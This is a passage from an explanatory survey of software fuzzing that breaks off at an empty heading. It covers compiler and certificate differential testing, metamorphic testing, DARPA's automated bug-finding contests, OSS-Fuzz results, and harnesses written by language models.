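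Csmith ran little code that the compilers' own tests had missed, contrary to what Yang and colleagues expected. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite raised the share of lines run from 75.13 to 75.58 percent, and the gain for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, was smaller still. The existing tests had already run most of the faulty code, but not with the combinations of features that made it fail. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to these bugs. AFL records pairs of blocks and their counts, which is more detailed than a list of lines, but it too could miss a combination that affects only the values a program computes.

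### A miscompiled expression

One of the GCC bugs affected the expression `(x/-1) != 1`, which tests whether x divided by −1 differs from 1. Division is slow, so GCC tries to remove it from comparisons of the form `(x/c1) != c2`, where `c1` and `c2` are constants. It first multiplies the constants. If the product is too large for the variable's type, x divided by `c1` can never equal `c2`, and GCC can replace the comparison with "true".

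Here the product is −1, which fits easily. GCC's check wrongly detected an overflow, and GCC replaced the expression with 0, which means false.

| x | x/−1 | Correct value of `(x/-1) != 1` | Value from GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

GCC's answer is right only when x is −1. The compiled program makes no invalid memory accesses, so AddressSanitizer would not report anything, and the program keeps running with the wrong value. If that value feeds into a global variable, the program's checksum will usually differ from the one it gives when built with another compiler. Yang and colleagues found that faulty safety checks like this one were the most common cause of the wrong-code bugs they examined.

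### The verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved mathematically that much of it preserves the meaning of the source code. Csmith still found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. One affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. CompCert's compiled code returned false, probably because it compared the two values as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into the largest number available.

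Two other bugs made the compiler produce an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor left out this limit because the developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such numbers. It did, so these bugs did not silently produce wrong answers.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the development version. Csmith had also found no errors of the kind common in other compilers' optimisers. Fuzzing found mistakes mainly in the parts the proof did not cover, which is good evidence for both methods.

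Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They had reason to expect some overlap, because many errors had overlapped in an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which people at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Yang and colleagues suggest that compilers' errors overlap less because most compiler bugs are in stages that work on an internal form of the program, which differs between compilers. They checked each failure by hand, so they would have noticed if most of the compilers had given the same wrong output, but they could not have noticed an error that every compiler shared.

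### Certificates

The majority answer is less reliable when programs implement a complicated rulebook. A browser decides whether to trust a website by checking its certificate, and the certificates of the authorities that vouch for it, against a long standard called X.509. If the library doing this check wrongly accepts a forged certificate, it doesn't crash, and the user sees a normal page. The libraries' own tests for this were limited. Slides on the frankencerts work list 54 test certificates for NSS, 44 for OpenSSL and 9 for MatrixSSL, and describe most of them as merely well-formed.

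For *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Brubaker, Jana and colleagues collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet. They recombined parts of these, along with some random values, into 8,127,600 artificial certificates called frankencerts. They gave the frankencerts to OpenSSL, NSS, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, PolarSSL, MatrixSSL, OpenJDK, Bouncy Castle and several browsers. The programs disagreed about 62,022 of the certificates. The researchers sorted the disagreements into 208 groups by combination of error codes, then traced them to 15 causes by reading the source code.

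One cause was a bug in GnuTLS. Certificates in the oldest format, version 1, have no field showing whether the holder may issue certificates to others. GnuTLS should have accepted a version 1 certificate as an authority only if the user had already chosen to trust it, but a mismatch between two settings made it accept any version 1 certificate as one. Where an application trusted a version 1 authority, anyone with a version 1 certificate from that authority could issue a fake certificate for any website. None of the real certificate chains the researchers collected would have triggered the bug, so ordinary use was unlikely to reveal it.

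Brubaker and colleagues say that their method gives no false positives, because every disagreement reflects a real difference between libraries. However, a few of the differences were harmless, because the standard leaves some choices open. In one case, most of the libraries were wrong. A certificate authority can limit another authority to issuing certificates for end users. The standard allows those end users to be authorities too, but every library except GnuTLS and MatrixSSL rejected their certificates. GnuTLS had implemented the rule correctly, so a majority vote would have wrongly counted its answer as an error. MatrixSSL accepted the certificates only because it ignored such limits.

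The frankencerts also missed a serious GnuTLS bug that had recently been discovered, because only malformed certificates trigger it and the generator always followed the certificate grammar.

### Arithmetic in encryption libraries

Encryption software does arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long, and a mistake there can weaken the encryption without any visible failure. The Fuzzing Project's *Fuzzing Math* describes how Hanno Boeck found one by connecting two libraries, OpenSSL and libgcrypt, to AFL. His harness used the first two bytes of each file to split the rest into three numbers. Each library then raised the first number to the power of the second and took the remainder after dividing by the third. If the results differed, the harness deliberately crashed so that AFL could detect the error.

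Boeck used AFL to find CVE-2015-3193, an error in how OpenSSL carried digits in code specific to one common type of processor. He no longer had the exact test code, so he published a reconstruction. Serebryany (2016), in *\[libFuzzer\] add a fuzzer test that finds CVE-2015-3193* adapted it for libFuzzer. The affected calculation is central to two widely used encryption methods, RSA and Diffie-Hellman. Boeck thought an attack on RSA unlikely because an attacker has almost no control over the numbers. He was more worried about Diffie-Hellman, because OpenSSL could reuse a temporary secret key for many connections, but he left the question to cryptographers.

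An earlier OpenSSL bug, in a function that squares numbers, affected only one in 2^128 inputs. At a billion random guesses a second, finding such an input would take about 10^22 years. Ralph-Philipp Weinmann, who already knew about the bug, still managed to find it with AFL and a very simple harness. AFL often inserts extreme values, so long carries probably come up far more often in its numbers than in random ones. AFL later found previously unknown arithmetic errors in other libraries, including NSS.

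MatrixSSL's developers responded to one of Boeck's reports by allowing only common sizes for one of the numbers. His test input had an unusual size, so it no longer triggered the bug. He then found an input of a common size that still gave a wrong result.

AFL did much worse on OpenSSL's code for HMAC, a method of detecting changes to a message. Encryption code often avoids branches that depend on the data, because an attacker could time them to learn secrets. AFL normally finds dozens of paths within seconds, but here it found only two, probably because only the input's length affected which path the code took. Comparing two libraries still works on such code, but AFL has almost no new paths to guide its choice of inputs.

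Guido Vranken's Cryptofuzz extends the comparison from one function to many. It gives the same operation, such as a hash or a signature check, to several libraries, including OpenSSL, libgcrypt and Botan, and stops if their results differ. Adding a library can expose errors in the others, and any operation added to the fuzzer applies to every library that supports it.

Threatpost's *Google's OSS-Fuzz Finds 1,000 Open Source Bugs* describes Google's Project Wycheproof as a collection of unit tests (small tests with expected results) that check for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The tests are based on known attacks. Unlike Cryptofuzz, Wycheproof can catch a mistake that every library makes, such as accepting the same invalid signature, because its tests specify the right answer. But nobody could have written a Wycheproof test for the carry error in CVE-2015-3193 without knowing which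 numbers to try.

### One program and related inputs

Some programs have no equivalent to compare with, but Boeck pointed out that a library can still be checked against itself. If it divides a by b and returns the quotient r and the remainder s, then r × b + s must equal a. Squaring a number must give the same result as multiplying it by itself.

Metamorphic testing applies the same idea to pairs of inputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks that it does. For example, shuffling a list before a program sorts it should not change the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, includes this method among the established ways to test a program without knowing the right output.

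SQLancer, a tool by Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su, does this for databases. Two databases are hard to compare, because each has its own dialect of the query language SQL and its own rules for converting values. SQLancer can instead split one query into three. Suppose a table lists five people aged 25, 32, 41 and 58, plus one whose age is missing:

| Query | Rows it should return |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 |
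| People for whom "age is over 30" is true | 3 |
| People for whom it is false | 1 |
| People for whom it is unknown | 1 |

Every row must fall into exactly one of the last three groups, so together they should add up to the full table. If the database uses a faulty shortcut for one of the conditions and loses a row, the total comes to four instead of five. SQLancer repeats this check with randomly generated tables and conditions, without working out which people are over 30. It has found wrong results in SQLite, even though SQLite's developers test it heavily.

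Su had earlier helped to devise a similar check for compilers. In 2014, Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, defined two programs as equivalent modulo a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in that set, whatever they do with other inputs. Their tool, Orion, uses this definition in three steps:

1. Compile a program without optimisation, run it on the chosen inputs, and record its output and which lines ran.
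2. Delete some of the statements that did not run, at random.
3. Compile the altered program with each optimisation setting, run it on the same inputs, and report a bug if the output has changed.

The deleted statements never ran, so removing them can't affect the output. But the compiler has to produce code that works for every possible input, so deleting them can change how it optimises the statements that remain.

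Orion found a Clang bug that the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning". Orion started with a small program from GCC's test suite, which every compiler handled correctly. The program checks a series of values and stops with an error if one is wrong. All the values were right, so the error statements never ran, and Orion deleted some of them. This made the function doing the checks short enough for Clang to copy into the code that called it. One optimisation then apparently read a three-byte record as a four-byte block. Another treated that as reading past the end of the record, which is undefined behaviour, and left out instructions needed to fill in the record.

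In eleven months the team filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM. By March 2014 the developers had confirmed 147 as separate bugs and fixed 110. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 (about 65 percent) produced wrong code, compared with a third for Csmith. Orion has around 1,500 lines of code, while Csmith has at least 30,000. The comparison overstates Orion's advantage, though, because 191 of the 195 reports started from programs that Csmith had written. None of those programs had triggered a bug before Orion altered them.

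Orion was less productive on existing open-source software. It found many inconsistencies, but the researchers could reduce only one, a crash, to a test case small enough to report. Still, at least one of the bugs found with random programs mattered to real users. After the team reported it, other people discovered that the same bug made GCC miscompile the video player mplayer.

The UC Davis project later counted 1,602 bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which developers had fixed 1,007. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) applies equivalent rewrites to the optimisation stage, which earlier studies of GCC and LLVM found to be more error-prone than the rest of the compiler.

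A program can pass all these checks if it is consistently wrong. Orion gets its expected output from the same compiler with optimisation off, so it misses an error that affects both runs in the same way. A database that returned no rows for any query would pass SQLancer's three-way check every time, because three empty results combine into an empty table.

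## What did fully automatic bug-finding systems achieve in DARPA's contests?

The fuzzers described so far relied on people to set them up, work out what each failure meant and decide how to fix it. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has run two contests for cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in August 2016 and used programs written for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025 and used real open-source projects, and its entrants could add large language models to their fuzzers. In both contests the organisers planted flaws for the systems to find, which allowed them to keep score but makes the results harder to apply to flaws that nobody knows about.

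### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's *Top Teams’ Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016) opens with Heartbleed and gives long-lived flaws like it as a reason for the contest. More than 100 teams started. In the qualifying event they had 24 hours to find memory errors in 131 unfamiliar programs and had to prove each error with an input that crashed the program. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest, and the teams' systems analysed the compiled machine code.

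Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas. Over 96 rounds on an isolated network, each system patched its own copies of the programs and tried to demonstrate flaws in its rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. Kerner (2016), in *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*, reports prizes of $2 million for Mayhem, $1 million for Xandra and $750,000 for Mechanical Phish.

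### Solving for a branch

Contest programs often checked for exact numbers, the magic-value obstacle that stops plain AFL. Mayhem used symbolic execution to get deeper into programs. This technique runs a program with an unknown, such as x, in place of the input and records the condition x must meet at each branch. A tool called a constraint solver then looks for a value that meets all the conditions.

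Slides on *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) use a program that prints "You win!" only if x is over 10 and x² equals 152,399,025. A solver finds the answer, 12,345, but a fuzzer that guesses numbers has almost no chance of finding it. Copying the compared value into the input, as AFL++ can do, would not help, because the program compares the square of x.

However, every branch that depends on the input can go either way, so a program with 20 such branches in a row has 2^20 paths, or about a million. Loops add more, and symbolic execution soon has too many paths to follow.

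Driller uses each method where the other is weak:

1. AFL fuzzes the program until it stops finding new paths.
2. Driller follows the inputs that AFL kept, and asks a solver for inputs that would turn off those paths into code that AFL has not reached.
3. AFL takes the solver's inputs and continues from there.

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 of the programs from the qualifying round, for up to 24 hours each. They left out five that involved communication between several programs.

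| Method | Programs crashed, of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Either of the two, run separately | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

AFL got stuck on 41 of the programs it could not crash. Driller's solver produced inputs that got AFL unstuck in 13 of these, and AFL then crashed nine more programs. In those 13, AFL's first run had found only 28 percent of the block pairs that Driller eventually reached. The solver's inputs added 15 percent, and AFL found the other 57 percent by building on them.

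One of the programs modelled electrical circuits. It began by asking for a mode number, and only 13980 and 809110 gave access to further code. AFL stopped making progress after 58 blocks of code. The solver supplied both numbers, and after a second round of solving AFL reached 271 more blocks on its own. A third round supplied the exact codes for particular circuit breakers. AFL then reached the part of the program those codes unlocked, where a missing check let it cause a crash after about two and a quarter hours.

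Driller had 64 extra processors for solving, shared among all the programs, so the comparison with AFL was not quite equal. But more computing power would not have helped AFL much with a check like the one on the mode number. Driller's total of 77 matched the best team's in the qualifying event, but Stephens and colleagues acknowledge having had more time to prepare.

### Rebuilt bugs and an unplanned one

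The organisers also rebuilt some famous bugs in contest programs, to see whether such systems could have dealt with them at the time. According to Dark Reading, six of the seven systems proved the existence of the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003, and six patched it. Six also patched Heartbleed, but only one could prove that flaw existed, probably because the leak causes no crash. A system may be able to patch a flaw it has not found by adding general protections to the whole program.

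The final also included a simplified version of crackaddr, a flaw in the mail server Sendmail. Researchers had used the flaw for about a decade as a test that analysis tools failed. In *DARPA’s Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle*, Kerner credits Mayhem with helping to solve it. These results show that the systems could handle the logic of a known bug in a program built around it, but not that a system would have found Heartbleed among all the code in OpenSSL.

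Nextgov's *Highlights from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that one team found a vulnerability the organisers had not intended. The people who wrote the programs knew that seven machines would attack their code, but they still missed a mistake in it.

In a reply to Eißfeldt's mailing-list post *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (2016), Zalewski said the contest programs were probably a legitimate benchmark, but that new bugs in real, well-fuzzed software would be stronger evidence. Brumley (2018), who led the team behind Mayhem, describes running it on 37,391 real programs from Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs, at about 28 cents each, but only 250 of them gave an attacker control of a command shell. Many of the programs had probably never been fuzzed, so the test was broad but not especially hard.

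### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran its second contest with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the organisers' database and the systems' code. Many of them had competed, some on the winning team, and others had organised the contest. They therefore had unusual access, and some had a stake in the conclusions.

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. Their systems ran unaided for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges, built from 24 open-source projects such as curl, Wireshark and systemd. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In 16 challenges the systems had to search a whole project, and in the other 32 they had to check a change to the code. A proof that a flaw existed earned up to two points, and a patch up to six. The organisers based most of the flaws on past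 vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 at the announcement, 25 in a later count |

The real flaw in the semifinal was in SQLite, according to DARPA (2024). The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), except for the later count, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some reports give a detection rate of 77 percent. By the later count, the systems also patched 12 of the 25 real flaws.

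DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported as "$152 Per Fix". But award slides by the programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, define a task as any successful submission, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on a static-analysis report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. The $152 figure probably includes duplicates, such as the more than 1,200 proofs that one system submitted for a single flaw. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 each, although seven teams were often searching for the same flaws.

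### What the language models added

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws ordinary fuzzers could find on their own. They used 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, repeated this three times and combined the results. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The researchers ran only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and a contestant could not have known which ones those were.

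The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. For 15 of these, the system was told which change to examine. Others needed input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or data that the program decompresses or decodes before use. A language model can often work out these requirements from the source code. Most teams had the model write a short Python script to produce the input, then passed the result to a fuzzer.

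Language models seem to have taken over much of the work that symbolic execution did in 2016. Only the winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, still included symbolic execution. It contributed 1.7 percent of Atlantis's results, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the remaining failures came from the oracle. Detecting one integer overflow needed UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which several teams had included, but only one handled the flaw correctly. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that replayed each input once threw away valid proofs. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, an easily triggered hang kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach other flaws.

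Patches had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the proofs and crash reports, then manually checked every patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Between 38 and 46 percent of those patches were wrong. Some put a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover. Among the contest systems that patched the most flaws, Atlantis and the runner-up, Buttercup, had lower error rates, 16 and 21 percent.

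The final scores are a weaker measure of these methods than they seem. Atlantis scored 392.8 points to Buttercup's 219.4, but much of the gap arose because other systems stopped working. Wireshark's compiled files took up about a terabyte, which probably disabled two systems, including Buttercup. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

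### Outside the contest

All seven teams published their systems, but more than six months later hardly anyone else could use them. Atlantis needed over 20 virtual machines in the contest's cloud environment, which had since shut down. Chin and colleagues, some of whom had built Atlantis, moved its three bug-finding parts to OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on a single machine. Each part took between one and about four working days.

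They then ran it on eight projects for 24 hours each, with 16 processor cores and at most $50 of language-model use per project. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When they wrote the paper, the projects' maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six.

This is close to the test Zalewski had asked for, since some of the projects had been through years of fuzzing. But others had only recently joined OSS-Fuzz, and Chin and colleagues don't break down the ten bugs by project. They also don't report running an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects with the same computing time, so it isn't clear how many of the bugs it would have missed. OSS-CRS also works only on projects that already have a harness, because it does not write one.

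### Planted and unplanted flaws

The systems missed 9 of the 63 planted flaws, but nobody can say how many real flaws they missed, because the total is unknown. The rate for planted flaws may not apply to real ones. If it did, the 25 real flaws found would be about 86 percent of those present, and only about four would be left in two dozen large projects.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Unlike a planted flaw, a real one has survived whatever review and fuzzing the project has already had. The organisers also chose how hard the planted flaws would be, and a different mix would have given a different rate. They made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and one other project easy to find, because they wanted to test patching there.

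The planted flaws also tested only one way a bug can escape notice, which is that nobody knows what input triggers it or, sometimes, exactly where it is. The flaws were in code that a harness could reach, and the organisers excluded five challenges from scoring because they had no harness. The flaws also followed patterns from past vulnerabilities, and a proof had to cause a visible failure such as a crash. The systems did well at finding these flaws, but the contest could not show whether they would recognise a kind of failure that the organisers had not thought of.

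The real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones about code that people have already searched. Twelve of the 18 real flaws that DARPA announced were in Java, which had only 23 of the 63 planted flaws. Years of fuzzing may have removed many of the easier flaws from the C projects, while the Java projects still had flaws that ordinary fuzzers rarely reach. The numbers are small, however, and most of the bugs that Atlantis found later were memory errors in C, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

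## What has continuous fuzzing found at the scale of OSS-Fuzz?

By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing open-source software, had helped developers fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. Many of those bugs had been in the code for months or years before anyone fuzzed it. OSS-Fuzz's fuzzing is continuous, meaning it runs permanently and retests each program as its code changes, whereas DARPA's contests lasted hours or days and used a fixed set of programs.

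Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Serebryany's *OSS-Fuzz*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, hints at the reason with "hello, Heartbleed!" Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) explains that memory errors in widely used open-source software can do serious harm, and that even experienced developers have trouble finding them by reading code. Google was already using tools to find these errors in Chrome. OSS-Fuzz offered the same tools, and the computers to run them on, to projects that were often run by volunteers.

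### From harness to fixed bug

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe how the service works:

1. A project's developers write one or more harnesses and instructions for building the software.
2. OSS-Fuzz regularly builds the latest version of the code with sanitizers.
3. ClusterFuzz, the system that manages the work on Google's machines, fuzzes each harness with libFuzzer, AFL or a similar tool called Honggfuzz.
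4. When a run fails, ClusterFuzz checks whether it already knows the bug. If not, it shortens the input and tests earlier versions of the code to find the change that introduced the problem.
5. It files a report that only the project's members can read.
6. It keeps rerunning the input on newer versions and marks the bug as fixed once the failure stops.
7. It publishes the report 30 days after the fix or 90 days after the discovery, whichever comes first.

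For example, a change to binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, introduced an integer overflow between 17 and 19 December 2019. ClusterFuzz reported it on 10 January 2020 and confirmed a fix the next morning. The report became public on 10 February.

OSS-Fuzz can't test a new version that it can't build. About 9.4 percent of builds fail, according to a study cited in *Raise or Check?* (2026).

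### The totals

*OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of the first five months, when the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day. The later totals come from Google's *Taking the next step* (2023) and from successive versions of Google's README for the project, also titled *OSS-Fuzz*.

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Several | 150 | – |
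| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| January 2021 | 375 | Over 25,000 | – |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | Over 8,800 |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | Over 10,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | Over 13,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the January 2021 figure counts bugs found and the later ones count bugs fixed. That difference probably explains why the total seems to have grown so little over the next two years. In April 2026, the README still listed the totals for May 2025.

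OSS-Fuzz found some of its early bugs in programs that people had already fuzzed heavily. In its first five months, it found 8 potential vulnerabilities in SQLite, 10 in FreeType and 17 in FFmpeg, a library for processing video and audio. Google (2014) had spent more than two years fuzzing FFmpeg on up to 2,000 processor cores, which led to over a thousand fixes. OSS-Fuzz found another carry error in OpenSSL's arithmetic, CVE-2017-3732.

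### Old bugs and new ones

Two large studies of the public reports seem to disagree about how long the bugs had existed. Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 bugs in 316 projects, reported between May 2016 and October 2020. They found that OSS-Fuzz took a median of 5 days to detect a bug after it entered the code, and that developers took a median of 5.3 days to fix it. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) analysed 44,102 reports published before 12 March 2022 and found that the median bug had existed for 324 days.

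The 324 days run from the change that introduced the bug to the change that fixed it. Developers responded to reports in a median of 2 days, so nearly all of that time usually passed before OSS-Fuzz detected the bug.

The studies measured a bug's lifetime from different starting points. Ding and Le Goues used ClusterFuzz's own estimate of when the bug appeared, which it makes by testing versions that OSS-Fuzz has built, so it probably can't date a bug to before the project joined. Keller and colleagues started from the fix and used the project's history to find the last change to the faulty lines, however long ago that was. If a developer made a mistake in 2010, the project joined OSS-Fuzz in 2018, and the fuzzer found the bug the next day, Keller's method would give the bug a lifetime of about eight years.

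Of the 8,114 bugs whose origin Keller and colleagues could trace, 47 percent were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. This figure is uncertain because the traced bugs are less than a fifth of the reports, and the method can pick the wrong change if the fix only worked around the problem. The researchers also used the date of each project's first reported bug as the date it joined, so that bug always counted as old. Zhu and colleagues found that 77 percent of OSS-Fuzz's bugs came from recent changes, so the share of old bugs is probably between a quarter and a half.

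*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examines when projects find their bugs, using about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. Nearly all of the projects ran one session a day.

| Session after joining | Share of projects that found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

The first session tests code that developers have already written and often released. More than a third of these projects therefore had a bug that fuzzing could expose almost at once, despite whatever tests and reviews they had. The true share may be higher, because some developers probably fuzzed their code and fixed the bugs before joining. A bug's age in these studies mostly reflects how long the code went unfuzzed, so it is a poor guide to how hard the bug was to find.

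At a rate of 2.19 percent, an average project finds a bug in about eight sessions a year. Many of these later bugs are in new code. In Keller's data, the number of reports declined over time in 95 percent of projects, but in only 52 percent when old bugs were excluded. Fuzzing seems to clear a backlog of old bugs without making developers much less likely to introduce new ones. One possible reason is that the person who introduced a bug fixed it only 46 percent of the time, so many developers may not learn of their mistakes.

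### Harnesses written by language models

A project can spend years in OSS-Fuzz and still have code that no harness reaches. When somebody writes a harness for that code, the fuzzer tests old code for the first time, much as it does when a project first joins.

In August 2023 Google began using language models to write harnesses. The model drafted a harness from examples, then fixed the errors that stopped it compiling. Google released the software as open source in January 2024 (*Scaling security with AI*, 2024). By November 2024, according to *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), the model could also run the harness, fix its mistakes and work out what had caused a crash.

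These harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects, raising coverage in one project from 77 lines to 5,434. They led to 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. SC Media's *Google's AI-powered fuzzing tool discovers 26 new vulnerabilities* reports that most were reads outside a buffer, the same general kind of error as Heartbleed. All 26 harnesses came from code-bison, a model now long out of date.

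One of the 26, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades, so it had gone undetected through the searches that followed Heartbleed and nearly eight years of OSS-Fuzz. Its severity score was only 4.3 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered bug hunting tool*. Google says the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. A person might have been able to write one that could, but nobody had.

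A model-written harness also exposed a vulnerability in cJSON, a JSON library, that an existing human-written harness for the same function had missed. Google explains that running a line of code does not test it in every state the program can be in, because options and settings change what the code does. A second harness for the same function can therefore be useful even if it reaches no new lines.

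Google credits AI with these finds, but the model wrote only the harnesses, and a conventional fuzzer generated the inputs. Google also does not report how many bugs the same number of human-written harnesses would have found, so the 26 vulnerabilities show that the AI-written harnesses are useful but not that they are better.

Later systems have also chosen what to test. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes HarnessAgent, which has a language model score a project's functions by relevance to security and then writes harnesses for up to 300 of them. HarnessAgent found memory errors in exiv2, lcms and libssh, although developers had already fixed some of them in newer versions.

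HarnessAgent also produced false alarms, because the model sometimes wrote harnesses that misused the library. For instance, a harness that releases memory the library still needs can cause a crash, but the bug is in the harness. A person has to read the code to discover this, which offsets some of the labour the model saved.

### How serious the bugs are

An obvious objection to the totals is that most of the bugs are minor. Ding and Le Goues sorted theirs by the harm that each type mainly causes:

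| Main effect | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops or becomes unusable | Timeouts, running out of memory | 52% |
| The program does something its authors did not intend | Integer overflows, failed assertions | 23% |
| The program may reveal data from memory | Reads past the end of a buffer | 14% |
| The program may corrupt memory | Writes past the end of a buffer | 2% |
| Other | | About 10% |

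Only the third and fourth rows cover the kinds of errors attackers most often want, and together they make up about a sixth of the bugs. OSS-Fuzz automatically labeled a slightly larger share, 21 percent of the bugs in Keller's data, as security-related. Early results had a similar mix, with memory leaks and errors that UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects making up about half of the first 1,000 bugs, according to Threatpost.

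Ding and Le Goues found that only 98 of the bugs they studied, or about 0.4 percent, had CVE numbers. The number of CVEs is a poor measure of severity, because someone has to request each one and developers often don't. Only 40 of the 438 writes past the end of a buffer had one, though these are among the most dangerous errors in the study. The count is probably too low, since a CVE entry need not mention OSS-Fuzz. The shortage matters because many companies decide which software to update using tools that check for CVEs.

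Keller and colleagues found that only 9.2 percent of the OSS-Fuzz bugs they studied were of the same type as a published vulnerability in the same project. Many of the published vulnerabilities involved faulty permission checks, weak encryption or running an attacker's commands, which don't usually cause a crash that OSS-Fuzz could detect.

### The work left to volunteers

Every bug report creates work for developers. Ding and Le Goues found that 22 percent of the bugs were still unfixed when they collected their data, and half of these had been open for more than 437 days. Bugs that could not be reproduced consistently were harder to fix. They made up 13 percent of all bugs, and developers left 86 percent of them unfixed. Reports also tend to come in bursts separated by long quiet periods, so a small team can face dozens at once.

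From 2017, Google paid projects $1,000 for joining OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 for integrating it fully into their development.

The complaint became a public dispute in 2025, when FFmpeg's maintainers accused Google of sending them "CVE slop". According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the report that provoked them came from Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, not from OSS-Fuzz. The bug was in code for playing a video format from Rebel Assault II, a game released in 1995, and affected only the game's first 10 to 20 frames. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* reports that Google rated the bug "medium-impact" and that FFmpeg's developers quickly fixed it.

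The maintainers objected that a very rich company was using AI to find faults in volunteers' code without supplying fixes or money. They also disliked a policy Google's security researchers had announced that July, of publishing a bug's details after 90 days even without a patch. OSS-Fuzz has the same deadline. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* reports that Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the XML library libxml2, stepped down because he could not keep up with unpaid security work.

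Google argues that attackers can find the same bugs. FFmpeg can open a file in an old format whether or not anyone still plays the game, so an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in that code by sending someone such a file. The format's age is therefore a weak reason to ignore the bug, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the repair.

The volume of reports has since grown, mainly because of AI tools other than OSS-Fuzz. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that messages to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, and that the main problem has changed from worthless reports to too many valid ones. Filtering helps with worthless reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which checks reduced thousands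 of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

### Automatic patches

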